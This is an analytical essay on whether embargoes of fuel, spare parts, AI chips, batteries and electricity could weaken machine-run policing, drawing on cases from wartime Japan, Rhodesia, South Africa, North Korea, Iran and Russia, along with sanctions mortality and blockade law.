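Embargoes on fuel and spare parts have grounded warplanes and kept fleets in harbour, but there is no well-documented case of police losing control of a population because they ran out of fuel or parts. Most of these embargoes took years to have much effect on the armed forces, and governments used that time to find other suppliers.

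### Japan runs out of oil

Japan imported about 37 million barrels of oil in 1940, roughly four-fifths of it from the United States. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Washington froze Japan's assets and stopped selling it oil. Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined in. Japan had about 43 million barrels in storage by December, and its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies rather than withdraw their troops.

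American investigators reconstructed Japan's imports of crude and refined oil after the war:

| Year beginning in April | Imports (million barrels) |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 37 |
| 1941 | 8 |
| 1942 | 10.5 |
| 1943 | 14.5 |
| 1944 | 5 |
| 1945 | 0 |

American submarines and aircraft disabled Japan's forces by sinking the ships that carried their oil. The embargo alone did not, because oil imports partly recovered after Japan captured the oilfields. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), Japan began the war with 6 million tons of large merchant ships and added 4.1 million. By the end, 8.9 million tons had been sunk or too badly damaged to sail.

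Japan's oil imports had stopped by April 1945. Stocks of aviation petrol fell below 1.5 million barrels, and commanders drastically cut pilot training and even combat missions. New pilots went into battle with little more than 100 hours of flying experience, while American pilots had about 600. The navy had moved most of its main fleet near Singapore in 1944 to be close to the oil, and most of the large warships that survived into 1945 sat in Japanese harbours as anti-aircraft batteries.

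Substitutes made little difference. Japan had planned to make 14 million barrels of fuel a year from coal but made only about 1 million in 1943. In the last year of the war, villagers dug up pine roots and distilled oil from them. They were producing 70,000 barrels of it a month by June 1945, but refiners had turned only about 3,000 barrels into petrol by the time the war ended.

Even then Japan still had some fuel. The Survey counted more than 9,000 aircraft in the home islands available for suicide attacks, which needed little training and no fuel for the return flight.

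The political police kept working throughout. They could travel by train or bicycle, and neighbourhood associations helped them keep watch on residents. In March 1945, when oil imports had almost stopped, the police arrested the philosopher Kiyoshi Miki for helping a communist fugitive. Miki died in a Tokyo prison on 26 September, six weeks after Japan announced its surrender. The political police were still holding prisoners in October, when the American occupation authorities abolished the force.

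### Rhodesia's neighbour and South Africa's coal

Britain imposed an oil embargo on Rhodesia on 17 December 1965, five weeks after the white minority government declared independence. Rhodesia's only refinery received its crude by pipeline from the port of Beira in Mozambique. No oil reached the refinery after 31 December, and it was still shut almost thirteen years later, according to a Commons debate in Hansard (1978).

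The Royal Navy patrolled off Beira for nine years to stop tankers from refilling the pipeline. Herbert Bowden, the Commonwealth secretary, says in Hansard (1967) that the patrol had kept the refinery closed and forced Rhodesia to buy more expensive fuel and ration petrol. He was right, but Rhodesia did not need crude oil if it could buy petrol and diesel refined elsewhere. Mobley (2002), in *The Beira Patrol*, calls the blockade ineffective and burdensome.

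Rhodesia's fuel came mainly from or through South Africa, where anyone could buy petrol and send it over the border. *Oil Ban Circumvented*, a 1966 newspaper report, put Rhodesia's needs under rationing at 70,000 to 83,000 gallons a day. That is at most 380,000 litres, or about 15 of the 25,000-litre tanks in which private Cuban companies now import fuel. Shell and BP later arranged for the French company Total to supply Rhodesia, and they supplied Total with the same amount elsewhere. British officials knew about the arrangement.

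Rhodesia's army and air force fought the guerrillas through the 1970s on this fuel, and its police went on detaining black nationalists without trial. Britain and its navy had failed in ten years to threaten the army's supplies, but South Africa, as Rhodesia's supplier, could do so within weeks. In 1976 South Africa's prime minister, John Vorster, wanted a settlement, so his government slowed deliveries of fuel and ammunition and withdrew helicopter crews it had lent to Rhodesia. That September, Ian Smith accepted in principle that majority rule would come within two years. The growing war and American diplomacy also pushed him to do so, and he stayed in office until 1979.

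South Africa faced an Arab oil embargo from late 1973. Iran did not take part and was South Africa's main supplier until the Shah fell in 1979 (Salon, 2006). After that, South Africa bought oil through intermediaries who hid the tankers' destinations. Sharife's *Liberia, flags of convenience and corporate capitalism* reports that P. W. Botha, who led the country for most of the 1980s, said it had paid R22 billion more than normal for oil between 1973 and 1984. That is about R1.8 billion a year.

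The government passed much of this cost on to motorists. Politicsweb's *BP in SA in the final decade of apartheid* explains that a state fund paid oil importers a premium, which motorists repaid through a fuel levy. South Africa also made petrol and diesel from its own coal. This industry once supplied more than a third of the oil the country used, according to Daily Investor's *Vital South African industry disappearing in front of everyone's eyes*, but it was too expensive to compete once sanctions ended.

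The UN arms embargo of 1977 weakened South Africa against a foreign air force but did not make its black townships harder to police. By 1987 the air force could not replace its ageing French fighters and was losing control of the sky over southern Angola to newer Soviet-built aircraft. Fuel shortages did the armed forces less harm and did not stop their campaigns in Angola. At home, the police patrolled the townships in locally built armoured vehicles and detained more than 20,000 people in the year after the government declared a national state of emergency in June 1986.

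### North Korea buys above the limit

In December 2017 the UN Security Council limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. American officials estimated that it had been importing about 4.5 million, so the limit amounted to a cut of 89%. The same resolution still allowed 4 million barrels of crude oil a year, most of which China sends through a pipeline.

North Korea first made up for the cap on its oil imports by smuggling. NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (2024) reports that 55 countries identified at least 87 illegal deliveries in the first eight and a half months of 2023. The deliveries would total 1.5 million barrels if the tankers were full.

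Russia then became an open supplier. *Russia Shipping Oil to North Korea Above UN Mandated Levels* (Holland, 2024) cites an American official who said Russia had shipped more than 165,000 barrels in a single month, a third of the yearly limit. Russia had also vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated such shipments. A group of governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work, but the team has no UN mandate.

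The Miami Herald reports that South Korea's intelligence service now believes North Korea's refined fuel imports in 2025 were more than seven times the limit. That would be at least 3.5 million barrels, over three-quarters of what the country imported before the limit. Officially reported imports were 483,139 barrels, just under the limit. The higher figure is an estimate by a hostile government, but the earlier shipments make it plausible.

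North Korea's armed forces have long been short of fuel. Outside estimates commonly give its pilots about 20 hours of flying a year, and they flew very little before 2017 too. There is no sign that shortages have loosened control at home, which relies heavily on informers, neighbourhood units and travel permits. Strict enforcement of the UN's fuel limits might not have changed this. The hypothetical fleet of 5,000 police vehicles used earlier as an example for Cuba would need about 115,000 barrels a year. North Korea could have supplied such a fleet with less than a quarter of the refined fuel the UN allowed it, without using any of its crude oil.

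### Iran's American aircraft

Fewer countries make spare parts than fuel, so parts might seem a better target. The longest test is Iran, which had bought hundreds of American fighters under the Shah. President Carter stopped military exports to Iran in November 1979, after militants took American diplomats hostage, and Iraq invaded ten months later.

The CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984) compares the fighter fleet at the start of that war with the fleet almost four years later:

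| Fighter | Owned, Sept 1980 | Working, Sept 1980 | Owned, July 1984 | Working, July 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-4 | 195 | 98 | 80 | 35 |
| F-5 | 175 | 105 | 80 | 20 |
| F-14 | 76 | 30 | 70 | 15 |
| Total | 446 | 233 | 230 | 70 |

The number of working fighters fell by 70%, but the embargo did not cause all of that drop. Iran lost nearly 200 aircraft in combat. If the 230 that remained in 1984 had been as reliable as the 1980 fleet, about 120 would have worked. Poorer reliability therefore accounts for about 50 of the drop of 163 working fighters, and the smaller fleet accounts for the rest. The embargo also contributed to the smaller fleet, since Iran could not buy replacements from the United States, and the CIA found that possible deals with Libya and China had failed.

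Purges, sabotage and a shortage of mechanics also weakened Iran's air force. The CIA estimated that the new government purged more than a third of the Shah's 400 fully qualified fighter pilots before the war. Some ground technicians resented the pilots and sabotaged their aircraft. Air & Space Magazine's *Persian Cats* blames the decline of the F-14 on heavy use and too few qualified mechanics, and rejects the usual explanation of missing parts. It reports 40 operational F-14s by 1984 and 25 by 1986, much higher than the CIA's count. The CIA was counting fully operational aircraft, so the two may have used different standards.

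Iranian mechanics stripped most of the grounded aircraft to repair the others. The number of aircraft in service rose slightly in the second half of 1983. The CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984), a study of satellite and aerial images, suggests one explanation is that mechanics had become better at stripping parts. Another is that pilots were flying with some systems broken. But by the summer of 1984, the mechanics had nearly run out of parts to take from the stripped aircraft.

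Smuggling worked best for parts that many countries used. Iran could buy tyres and seats fairly easily, and it obtained parts for its military Boeing 707s and 747s by re-registering the planes as civilian aircraft. Electronics cost far more and came by roundabout routes. Only the United States made parts for the F-14, and those were almost impossible to find. Iran also tried to make F-4 engine parts at home, with help from Swiss and Filipino technicians, but had little success. In 1985 and 1986, the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran missiles and air-defence parts, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon.

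The F-14 survived in Iran for another four decades. Iran became the only operator after the US Navy retired the aircraft in 2006, and kept buying parts through a long-running smuggling ring, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* cites aviation historian Tom Cooper's estimate that ten of the original 79 still worked before the 2026 war. Israeli air strikes then destroyed most or all of them.

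The number of working F-14s halved in the first four years of the war with Iraq but fell by only about a third in the next forty years. The slower decline was largely due to peace, but Iran could also fly its remaining aircraft less often and give them the best parts. The depletion formula, which assumes a constant loss rate, would have predicted neither the rapid early fall nor the long survival.

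The embargo on spare parts did not make Iranians harder to police. In the early 1980s, while its fighter jets were rusting, the government crushed an armed uprising by the People's Mojahedin, a leftist Islamist group. The Revolutionary Guards and local committees did this with rifles, cars and informers. The embargo may have helped protect the clerics from a coup. The clerics distrusted the air force more than the army or navy, and they had officers arrested in 1981 and 1983 for plotting to bomb Ayatollah Khomeini's home. For a time they banned fighter patrols within 65 kilometres of major cities.

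Fighter jets also need far more fuel than police cars. An F-14 holds about 9,000 litres in its internal tanks, enough to run 900 police cars for a day at 10 litres each. A government that can no longer supply an air force may therefore still have plenty of fuel for its police.

### Russia's airlines since 2022

Iran was using its fighter jets in a war while its mechanics looked for spare parts. Russia's airlines show how an embargo affects complex machines that are not being lost in combat, although airliners are not security equipment.

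Russia's passenger fleet included 817 foreign-made aircraft in April 2022, two months after Western governments banned sales of aircraft and parts to the country, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023). Russian airlines had leased many of them from Western companies and refused to return them. Airbus and Boeing stopped providing parts and technical support.

New supply routes opened within months. In November 2022 a Ural Airlines Airbus went out of service after landing in Yekaterinburg. Three days later a navigation part declared at more than $250,000 arrived from the American company Northrop Grumman, and the aircraft was flying again within another week. Aviación al Día's *How Russia keeps its Western aircraft fleet operational* (2023), which reprints a Reuters investigation, traces at least $1.2 billion of imported parts.

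Russia built a network of 360 companies to obtain sanctioned aircraft parts, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Has Imported 1Bln Euros in Sanctioned Aircraft Parts Since 2022* (2025). China exported at least $961 million of aircraft parts to Russia between March 2022 and February 2026, four times as much as in the previous four years, according to UNITED24 Media's *India tied to supply chains sending sanctioned aircraft parts to Russia*.

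Airlines also stripped aircraft for parts. Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated in 2023 that this involved 25–30% of the fleet but acknowledged that nobody had precise data. Airlines sometimes acquired whole aircraft to take apart. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian aviation near collapse as spare parts run out* (2025) reports that the cargo airline Volga-Dnepr agreed to give eight Boeings to Aeroflot, the state airline, for this purpose.

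The same article relays a Ukrainian intelligence forecast that Russia's civilian fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026, but that did not happen. In June 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant found that 130 of the 673 aircraft at the eleven largest airlines were out of service, according to Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026). About 10% would be normal in summer, so the embargo had perhaps grounded an extra 63 aircraft after more than four years.

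The average hides large differences between airlines, which CargoForwarder's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* (2026) sets out:

| Airline | Fleet | Out of service | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroflot group (state-owned) | 349 | 37 | 11% |
| S7 | 104 | 33 | 32% |
| Nordwind | 27 | 12 | 44% |
| Azur Air | 23 | 17 | 74% |

The state airline has suffered least. This is consistent with the government influencing who gets scarce parts, but the figures do not prove that it did. S7's trouble comes mainly from the American engines on its Airbus A320neos, which are among the newest aircraft in Russia. The engines need regular overhauls that only foreign workshops can do. Long-haul aircraft are also hard to keep flying because they are rarer and their parts are harder to find. Fewer than 60 of 93 foreign wide-body aircraft were working in February 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Sanctions ground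 over a third of Russia's long-haul passenger planes*. Russian airlines now have some landing gear repaired in Iran, which has decades of experience with such repairs.

Russia has found building its own aircraft much harder than finding parts. Its factories completed only 13 commercial jets in the first three years after the invasion, according to Air Data News' *Only 13 commercial aircraft built in Russia since Ukraine invasion*. Their best hope is the MC-21, whose maker had to replace its foreign engines, composite wing and other components with heavier, more expensive Russian ones. People in the industry told Roslyakov (*Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline*, 2026) that Russia had so far avoided a safety crisis but that its fleet would keep shrinking.

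The Russian regulator's pessimistic forecast is that 339 of 1,135 aircraft will retire by 2030, according to Interfax's *Federal Air Transport Agency expects over 300 airplanes, 200 helicopters to retire* (2025). Only 109 of those retiring are foreign, and some of the Russian ones are more than 50 years old. The government is worried enough to look for complete aircraft abroad, and in the autumn of 2026 it proposed leasing airliners from Vietnam with crews and maintenance, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). Vietnamese airlines would risk American or European sanctions if they agreed.

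A surveillance system could decline in much the same way. The newest servers might fail first because they depend most on the manufacturer, while older ones keep running on parts from scrapped machines. The security service could also take servers from universities and banks, as Aeroflot took Boeings from Volga-Dnepr. A police force can tolerate more faults than an airline can, because server crashes don't kill people.

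### How much electricity surveillance needs

Servers need a constant supply of electricity but no petrol. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Surveillance would use a small part of even a poor country's supply.

Cuba generates about 15 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, North Korea 25 and Iran 380, according to recent published estimates. The table compares these figures with the electricity used by three data centres from the earlier examples, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The first is used to read every text message sent by 10 million people. The second has the 4,000 accelerators that the ruler in the depletion example needed. The third is used to write a daily case file on each of those 10 million people.

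| Data centre | Power needed | Share of Cuba's output | Share of North Korea's | Share of Iran's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 chips | 0.33 MW | 0.02% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| 4,000 chips | 5.6 MW | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 23,000 chips | 32 MW | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.07% |

Cuba has about 10 million people, so its column needs no adjustment. Iran has about nine times as many, but daily case files on everyone there would still take less than 1% of its electricity. The 23,000 chips in the third data centre were a minimum. If the centre needed three times as many, it would use almost 6% of Cuba's supply. Cuba's electricity output has fallen during the fuel shortage of 2026. If output halved, all the Cuban percentages would double.

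A ruler could protect the first two data centres without most people noticing. Cuba's grid managers already spare circuits that serve hospitals and other essential sites from most scheduled power cuts, and they could spare one more. If the grid failed completely, diesel generators for the smallest data centre would burn about 2,100 litres a day, so a 25,000-litre tank would last nearly 12 days. Generators for the largest would burn about 210,000 litres a day, which would be much harder to hide or smuggle.

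### Short-lived parts

Iran and Russia kept old aircraft in service because most of an aircraft lasts for decades. Iran's Phoenix missiles, the main long-range weapon of its F-14s, deteriorated much faster, and only the United States made them. By 1984 the CIA found that many barely worked because of bad storage, poor maintenance and missing parts, and that the coolant they needed was also scarce. The F-14s could still fly and use their radar, but they had largely lost the use of these missiles.

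Police drones may have the same weakness. Their frames could last for years, but their batteries wear out quickly and deteriorate even in storage. Stripping old drones for parts would not help much, since their batteries would be worn out too. Flying less often would save batteries, as it saved Iran's fighters, but a ruler who had replaced his patrol officers with drones could not ground them for long.

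But batteries are much easier to replace than Phoenix missiles, and a local workshop can assemble a pack from loose cells. Drones would be more vulnerable to an embargo on parts with no civilian substitute, which may include some motors, sensors and radio chips.

### When the whole grid fails

In a national blackout, a security service's data centre with its own generators would soon have little to analyse. The batteries in mobile phone masts run out within hours, and people cannot charge their phones.

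Preventing this would take fairly little fuel. Suppose a country has 2,000 phone masts, each using 3 kilowatts. A small generator at each mast would burn about 25 litres a day, so the whole network would need 50,000 litres a day, the same as the 5,000 police vehicles. But each mast would need its own generator, and with 200-litre tanks, drivers would have to make 250 deliveries a day, through dark streets and past people who might want to steal the fuel. Cameras are even more scattered. Solar panels and batteries could power some of them, but these too would mostly have to be imported.

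Repeated failures of the national grid, such as Cuba's in 2026, would therefore threaten automated coercion more than an ordinary electricity shortage would. Human police depend less on communications networks. In November 2019 the Iranian government cut off almost all internet access for about a week during protests over petrol prices, and its security forces still shot hundreds of people and ended the protests. Machines that needed internet access to receive orders or identify people could not have done the same.

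## Who could impose such an embargo, and who would pay for it?

No single government could cut off everything a machine police force needs. The United States and its allies control the best AI chips and the machines that make them, while China makes most of the world's drones, batteries and magnets. A complete embargo would need both sides, and each could retaliate against the other by withholding its own supplies.

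### Who controls each supply

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each stage of AI production is with an index that adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares. A single supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 4 × 25², or 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Supply | Who leads | Index |
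|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands) | 10,000 |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | China | about 9,800 |
| Processed graphite, for batteries | China | 8,649 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory | TSMC (Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Processed rare earths, for magnets | China | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three South Korean and American firms | 4,174 |
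| Cloud computing | Mainly American firms | 1,410 |

The scores for minerals treat each country as one supplier because its government decides whether to grant export licences. Geology doesn't explain most of the concentration in supply. Akimitsu found that refining is more concentrated than reserves for every mineral with reported reserves, so other countries could build refineries if they were willing to pay and wait.

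TSMC also makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI. Japan supplies many of the chemicals and machines that chip factories need. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* shows that the United States and six partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, together dominate the supply of many other inputs.

China's share of the remaining supplies is just as large. In 2024 it refined about 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and made 94% of the strongest permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). It carries out 80% or more of many stages of battery production. CEPA, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has 80–90% of the world drone market.

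Even China might struggle to keep magnets from a determined police force. A small drone motor contains 5–15 grams of magnet, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*, so a fleet of 10,000 drones with four motors each would contain at most 600 kilograms. China exported 58,000 tonnes of these magnets in 2024, about 100,000 times as much.

Trade and finance often run through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can exploit it, which Farrell and Newman (2019) call "weaponised interdependence". The government can watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) or cut an opponent off (the chokepoint effect). To do either, it also needs laws and agencies that can make the companies at the hub obey.

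Their two main examples show why that condition matters. The United States and its European allies could, if they agreed, order the network that banks use for payment messages to cut off a country. Washington could collect information from American internet companies without anyone's consent, but it could not legally force them to cut another country off from the internet.

Farrell and Newman argued against scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected dependence to be mutual and new hubs to appear. For AI supplies, both sides seem partly right. Governments that control hubs have great power over small buyers, but the United States and China each control hubs that the other needs.

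### A small state on its own

A small state without a powerful ally is the easiest target. It would have to import nearly all its equipment, and refusing to sell would cost the suppliers almost nothing. At about $31,000 each, the 4,000 accelerators in the earlier examples would cost $124 million, less than a day's sales for Nvidia. The supply chain for new AI chips is also narrow enough to monitor, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out, although monitoring it would not help with chips already in circulation.

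The United States could not impose such an embargo alone, because the cameras, drones and batteries would probably come from China. China has occasionally joined such measures, as when it voted in 2017 for UN limits on North Korea's fuel imports. But it would need a reason to treat surveillance equipment, which its companies export widely, as a danger.

Cuba shows how exposed a small state can be. In *Siege Warfare by Other Means*, Gordon (2026) describes how American measures in 2026 stopped fuel deliveries, drove out investors and led banks to end their services. She is right that Cuba could not quickly replace so many suppliers at once, but she goes too far in arguing that nothing its government could have done would have substantially reduced the damage. The grid was already failing, and Havana reportedly turned down a conditional offer of fuel.

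### A state with a patron

An outside patron can undo an embargo without breaking any law of its own. RUSI (2025), the British institute that counted foreign components in Russian weapons, found that China was tightening controls on drone parts for Ukraine while more parts flowed to Russia. Both armies depend on Chinese motors and sensors, so Chinese officials can favour one of them by how they grant export licences.

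The sender then has to pressure the patron. President Trump's threat of tariffs on Cuba's suppliers, for example, influenced Mexico far more than Russia. If the patron were China, the sender would also risk its own supply of magnets and batteries, and it might well decide that an embargo on a third country's police was not worth that risk.

### China

Foreign governments could deny China the best accelerators and the machines to make them, and several are already trying to. They could withhold little else that a police force needs. China has 24% of the world's capacity to make chips and 30% of its capacity to assemble and test them, but only 6% of chip design and 3% of design software and licensed designs, according to Evertiq (2025).

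Chinese companies can supply the chips for ordinary surveillance, though perhaps not for a very large model that acts as a case officer for every citizen. An embargo might therefore limit how much judgement China's police could hand over to machines, but it would not take away their cameras and drones.

### The United States

If the concern is machine-run repression, the list of possible targets should include the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, even though an embargo on it sounds far-fetched. American chip designers and cloud companies depend on Asian manufacturing, memory and assembly, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). TSMC is reducing this dependence and will spend another $100 billion on American facilities, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*.

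Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together stop most of the supply of new accelerators. But all four rely on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts. American companies also own more accelerators than anyone else, which would keep working for years.

China would have fewer reasons to hesitate. In 2024 it cut off battery supplies to Skydio, an American drone maker, which then had to ration them. Most models on the Pentagon's list of approved drones contain Chinese motors, according to an opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026). A Chinese embargo could ground many American drones, at least until other suppliers caught up, but it would not stop the data centres.

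An embargo is weakest against the two governments that could most easily build automated coercion, because the same skills and factories would let them replace what others withhold or punish those who withhold it. A rich oil monarchy would be more vulnerable, since it could buy an automated police force without making any of the parts and would then depend on foreign suppliers. It would still have its own energy, though, and could threaten to withhold oil.

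### Retaliation with minerals

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe temporarily closed factories. European prices for some of the materials reached six times those in China.

The higher price was a smaller problem than the lost supply. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). Even at six times the price, they would add less than 5% to the cost of a car, but a factory cannot finish the car without rare-earth magnets. Akimitsu likewise argues that the danger for AI hardware is losing an input, because paying more for it hardly changes the price of the final product.

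On 9 October 2025, China extended the controls to five more rare earths, several battery materials and the equipment for processing them. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad if certain Chinese materials accounted for more than 0.1% of their value. The United States has long applied a similar rule to chips. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of China's controls could endanger $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China.

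The threat worked. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed to a truce. China paused the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule applying its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

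Other controls have stayed in force. Exporters still need licences for the original seven rare earths (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, but sales to American military users remain forbidden (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

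Restricting exports encourages buyers to find other suppliers. China's share of rare earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to fall to 70% by 2035 if new plants open on time. Replacing Chinese magnets will take longer, because the magnet factories planned outside China could use only about a third of the rare earths that new mines should produce. American chip controls have similarly given Chinese buyers a reason to support Chinese chipmakers.

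### Retaliation by closing a strait

Iran controls no advanced technology, but a quarter of the world's seaborne oil passed its coast through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran closed the strait soon after the war began in February 2026. Taghizade, in *The Hormuz Closure and the Limits of Sanctions*, reports that traffic fell from 151 tankers a day to four or five. The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, passed $100 a barrel on 8 March and later peaked at $126.

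The closure soon damaged a separate set of American sanctions. For ten months Washington had pressed India to buy less Russian oil, and Russia's share of Indian imports had fallen from 36% to 31%. India normally received most of its crude through Hormuz and had about a month's supply in its strategic reserves. On 5 March the US Treasury gave Indian refiners a 30-day waiver to buy Russian oil that was already at sea. About 65 million barrels, or roughly two weeks of India's imports, were within a month's sailing of the country.

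Washington then applied the same idea to Iran, which it was bombing at the time. On 20 March it allowed buyers to take about 170 million barrels of Iranian crude waiting offshore. The Indian company Reliance bought 5 million barrels at $7 above the Brent price, a purchase that would have been worth more than $500 million.

The waivers show that a sender may relax an embargo when keeping it would hurt its friends or its own voters too much. But they covered only oil already at sea and did not reopen normal banking channels, and Washington began its own blockade of Iran three weeks later. Taghizade's conclusion that the closure had made American sanctions "operationally irrelevant" is therefore too strong.

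Iran's leverage over oil exports also weakened with use. By mid-October, exports from the Middle East had passed their pre-war level, partly because exporters had found other routes. The data company Kpler estimated that flows through Hormuz itself were back to about 82% of normal.

### How many people sanctions kill

The best-known recent estimate, by Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) in *The Lancet Global Health*, is that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the UN were associated with 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95% confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). That is 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, and more than five times the yearly number of battle deaths in the world's wars over the same period.

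The study used death rates by age for 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. It compared each country's death rates under sanctions with its rates at other times, after allowing for worldwide trends, income, war and other factors. It also gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones. Sanctions were associated with a rise of about 9% in death rates among children under five and about 2% among people aged 60 to 80.

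The obvious objection is that governments impose sanctions on countries already in trouble, as Licht argued about the survival of leaders. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They checked whether death rates were already rising before sanctions began. They found no clear rise beforehand, but infant mortality was about 6% higher in the first three years of economic sanctions and about 10% higher after six years.
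- They used votes in the UN General Assembly to predict which countries would face sanctions. A country that votes differently from Washington is more likely to face them, but its votes should not directly affect its babies' health. Sanctions still raised infant mortality in this test.

Neither test is conclusive. A coup could bring sanctions and wreck the hospitals in the same month, leaving no earlier rise to detect. Governments that vote against the United States may also run their economies worse, although most of the results held when the researchers controlled for economic policy. The researchers also have interests to weigh. Rodríguez directs the organisation Oil for Venezuela, and the study's funder, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, has long criticised American sanctions.

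Majdzadeh (2026) notes in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* that Iran's life expectancy shows no clear break when sanctions changed, despite decades of severe pressure. He thinks families and hospitals may have absorbed much of the harm through higher costs and interrupted treatment. Iran's case does not refute the estimate, which is an average over many countries, but it is a reason not to apply that average to any one of them.

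The evidence on UN sanctions is inconsistent. Rodríguez and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on deaths, whereas an earlier study that Majdzadeh cites linked UN sanctions to a loss of 1.2–1.4 years of life expectancy. Most UN programmes since the 1990s have been fairly narrow, so an average across them could easily hide a disaster like the one in Iraq. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (2023), a review by Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, found that the effects differ between episodes and that the causes are hard to separate.

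The political scientist John Mearsheimer stretched the estimate much further, saying that American sanctions had murdered about 38 million people since 1971. Oberg (2026), himself a strong critic of sanctions, objects in *What Mearsheimer Gets Right — and Wrong — About 38 Million Sanctions Deaths* that the study also covers European sanctions and estimates excess deaths statistically. Multiplying the study's yearly figure by 50 would also be wrong, because sanctions were much less common in the 1970s than in 2012–21.

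The true number could be well below 564,000, but even a quarter of that estimate would mean sanctions kill about 140,000 people a year.

### What the law of blockade forbids

The main modern statement of the law on blockades is the San Remo Manual of 1994, a guide to existing rules written by legal and naval experts, not a treaty. The manual forbids a blockade whose sole purpose is to starve civilians or deny them other things they need to survive. It also forbids one that can be expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the direct military advantage.

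The word "sole" makes the first rule easy to satisfy, since a government can nearly always name another purpose. The second is harder to satisfy. If a blockade is meant to turn people against their government, their hardship is part of the plan, and the military advantage is difficult to identify.

If civilians run short of food, the manual requires the blockading navy to let relief through, though it may search the ships and insist on neutral supervision. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which the United States, Cuba and Iran have ratified, protects the passage of medical supplies and of essential food for children under 15, pregnant women and new mothers. A 1977 protocol bans starving civilians as a method of warfare, but neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it.

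These rules do not mention fuel. A navy could let all food and medicine through and still leave a city without water by stopping the diesel for its pumps. Lawyers can argue that such fuel is essential for survival, but a captain deciding whether to stop a tanker has no simple list to consult. Iran's closure of Hormuz is easier to judge, because a blockade must not cut off neutral ports, and several of the Gulf's ports belonged to countries not attacking Iran.

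The rules on blockade apply only in armed conflict. The same shortages can occur without a navy if banks refuse payments or a tariff threat deters a supplier. Human rights law may limit such measures, but governments disagree about whether it protects people in other countries from their sanctions.

### Would a narrow embargo spare civilians?

A narrow embargo would probably kill far fewer people than a broad one. Rodríguez and colleagues found that economic sanctions were associated with higher death rates in at least six of the seven age groups they studied, while weapons sanctions were associated with higher death rates in only two. When they tested the two kinds together, weapons sanctions had the weaker effect.

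An embargo on accelerators would probably harm civilians least, since few households or clinics depend on them directly, but would be the slowest to weaken the police. An embargo on drone batteries and motors would work sooner, but civilians need many of the same cells and cheap chips for phones, home solar power and medical equipment. Cutting off fuel would be the worst option, because a ruler could reserve the little power his data centre needs and leave everyone else with the shortage.

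Sanctions can also block trade that they legally allow, because banks and suppliers often refuse lawful sales for fear of a penalty. Majdzadeh lists this among the ways sanctions damage health. For example, a manufacturer might stop selling hospital scanners to a country rather than check whether the embargo allows each computer inside them.

Even suspending aid, which helped bring down Banda in Malawi, can be deadly, because some of the money pays for midwives and vaccines. Think Global Health describes a study of 88 aid sanctions on 67 poorer countries between 1990 and 2019. Infant mortality rose by an average of 3.1%, under-five mortality by 3.6% and maternal mortality by 6.4%.

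The number of deaths also depends on the ruler. Suppose feeding a family through an embargo costs him $300 a year. If the family works and pays $500 in tax, he gains by feeding it. If machines have replaced its workers and it pays no tax, he gets only its good behaviour for his $300. He may save money by letting it go hungry if drones and cameras can control it for less.

This does not fully constrain present-day rulers either. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that 77% of the deaths were among people under 15 or aged 60 to 80, most of whom are outside the workforce. A ruler can therefore lose many citizens to sanctions without losing many workers. The age pattern does not show that rulers chose to abandon the very young and the old, who are more vulnerable to disease anyway.

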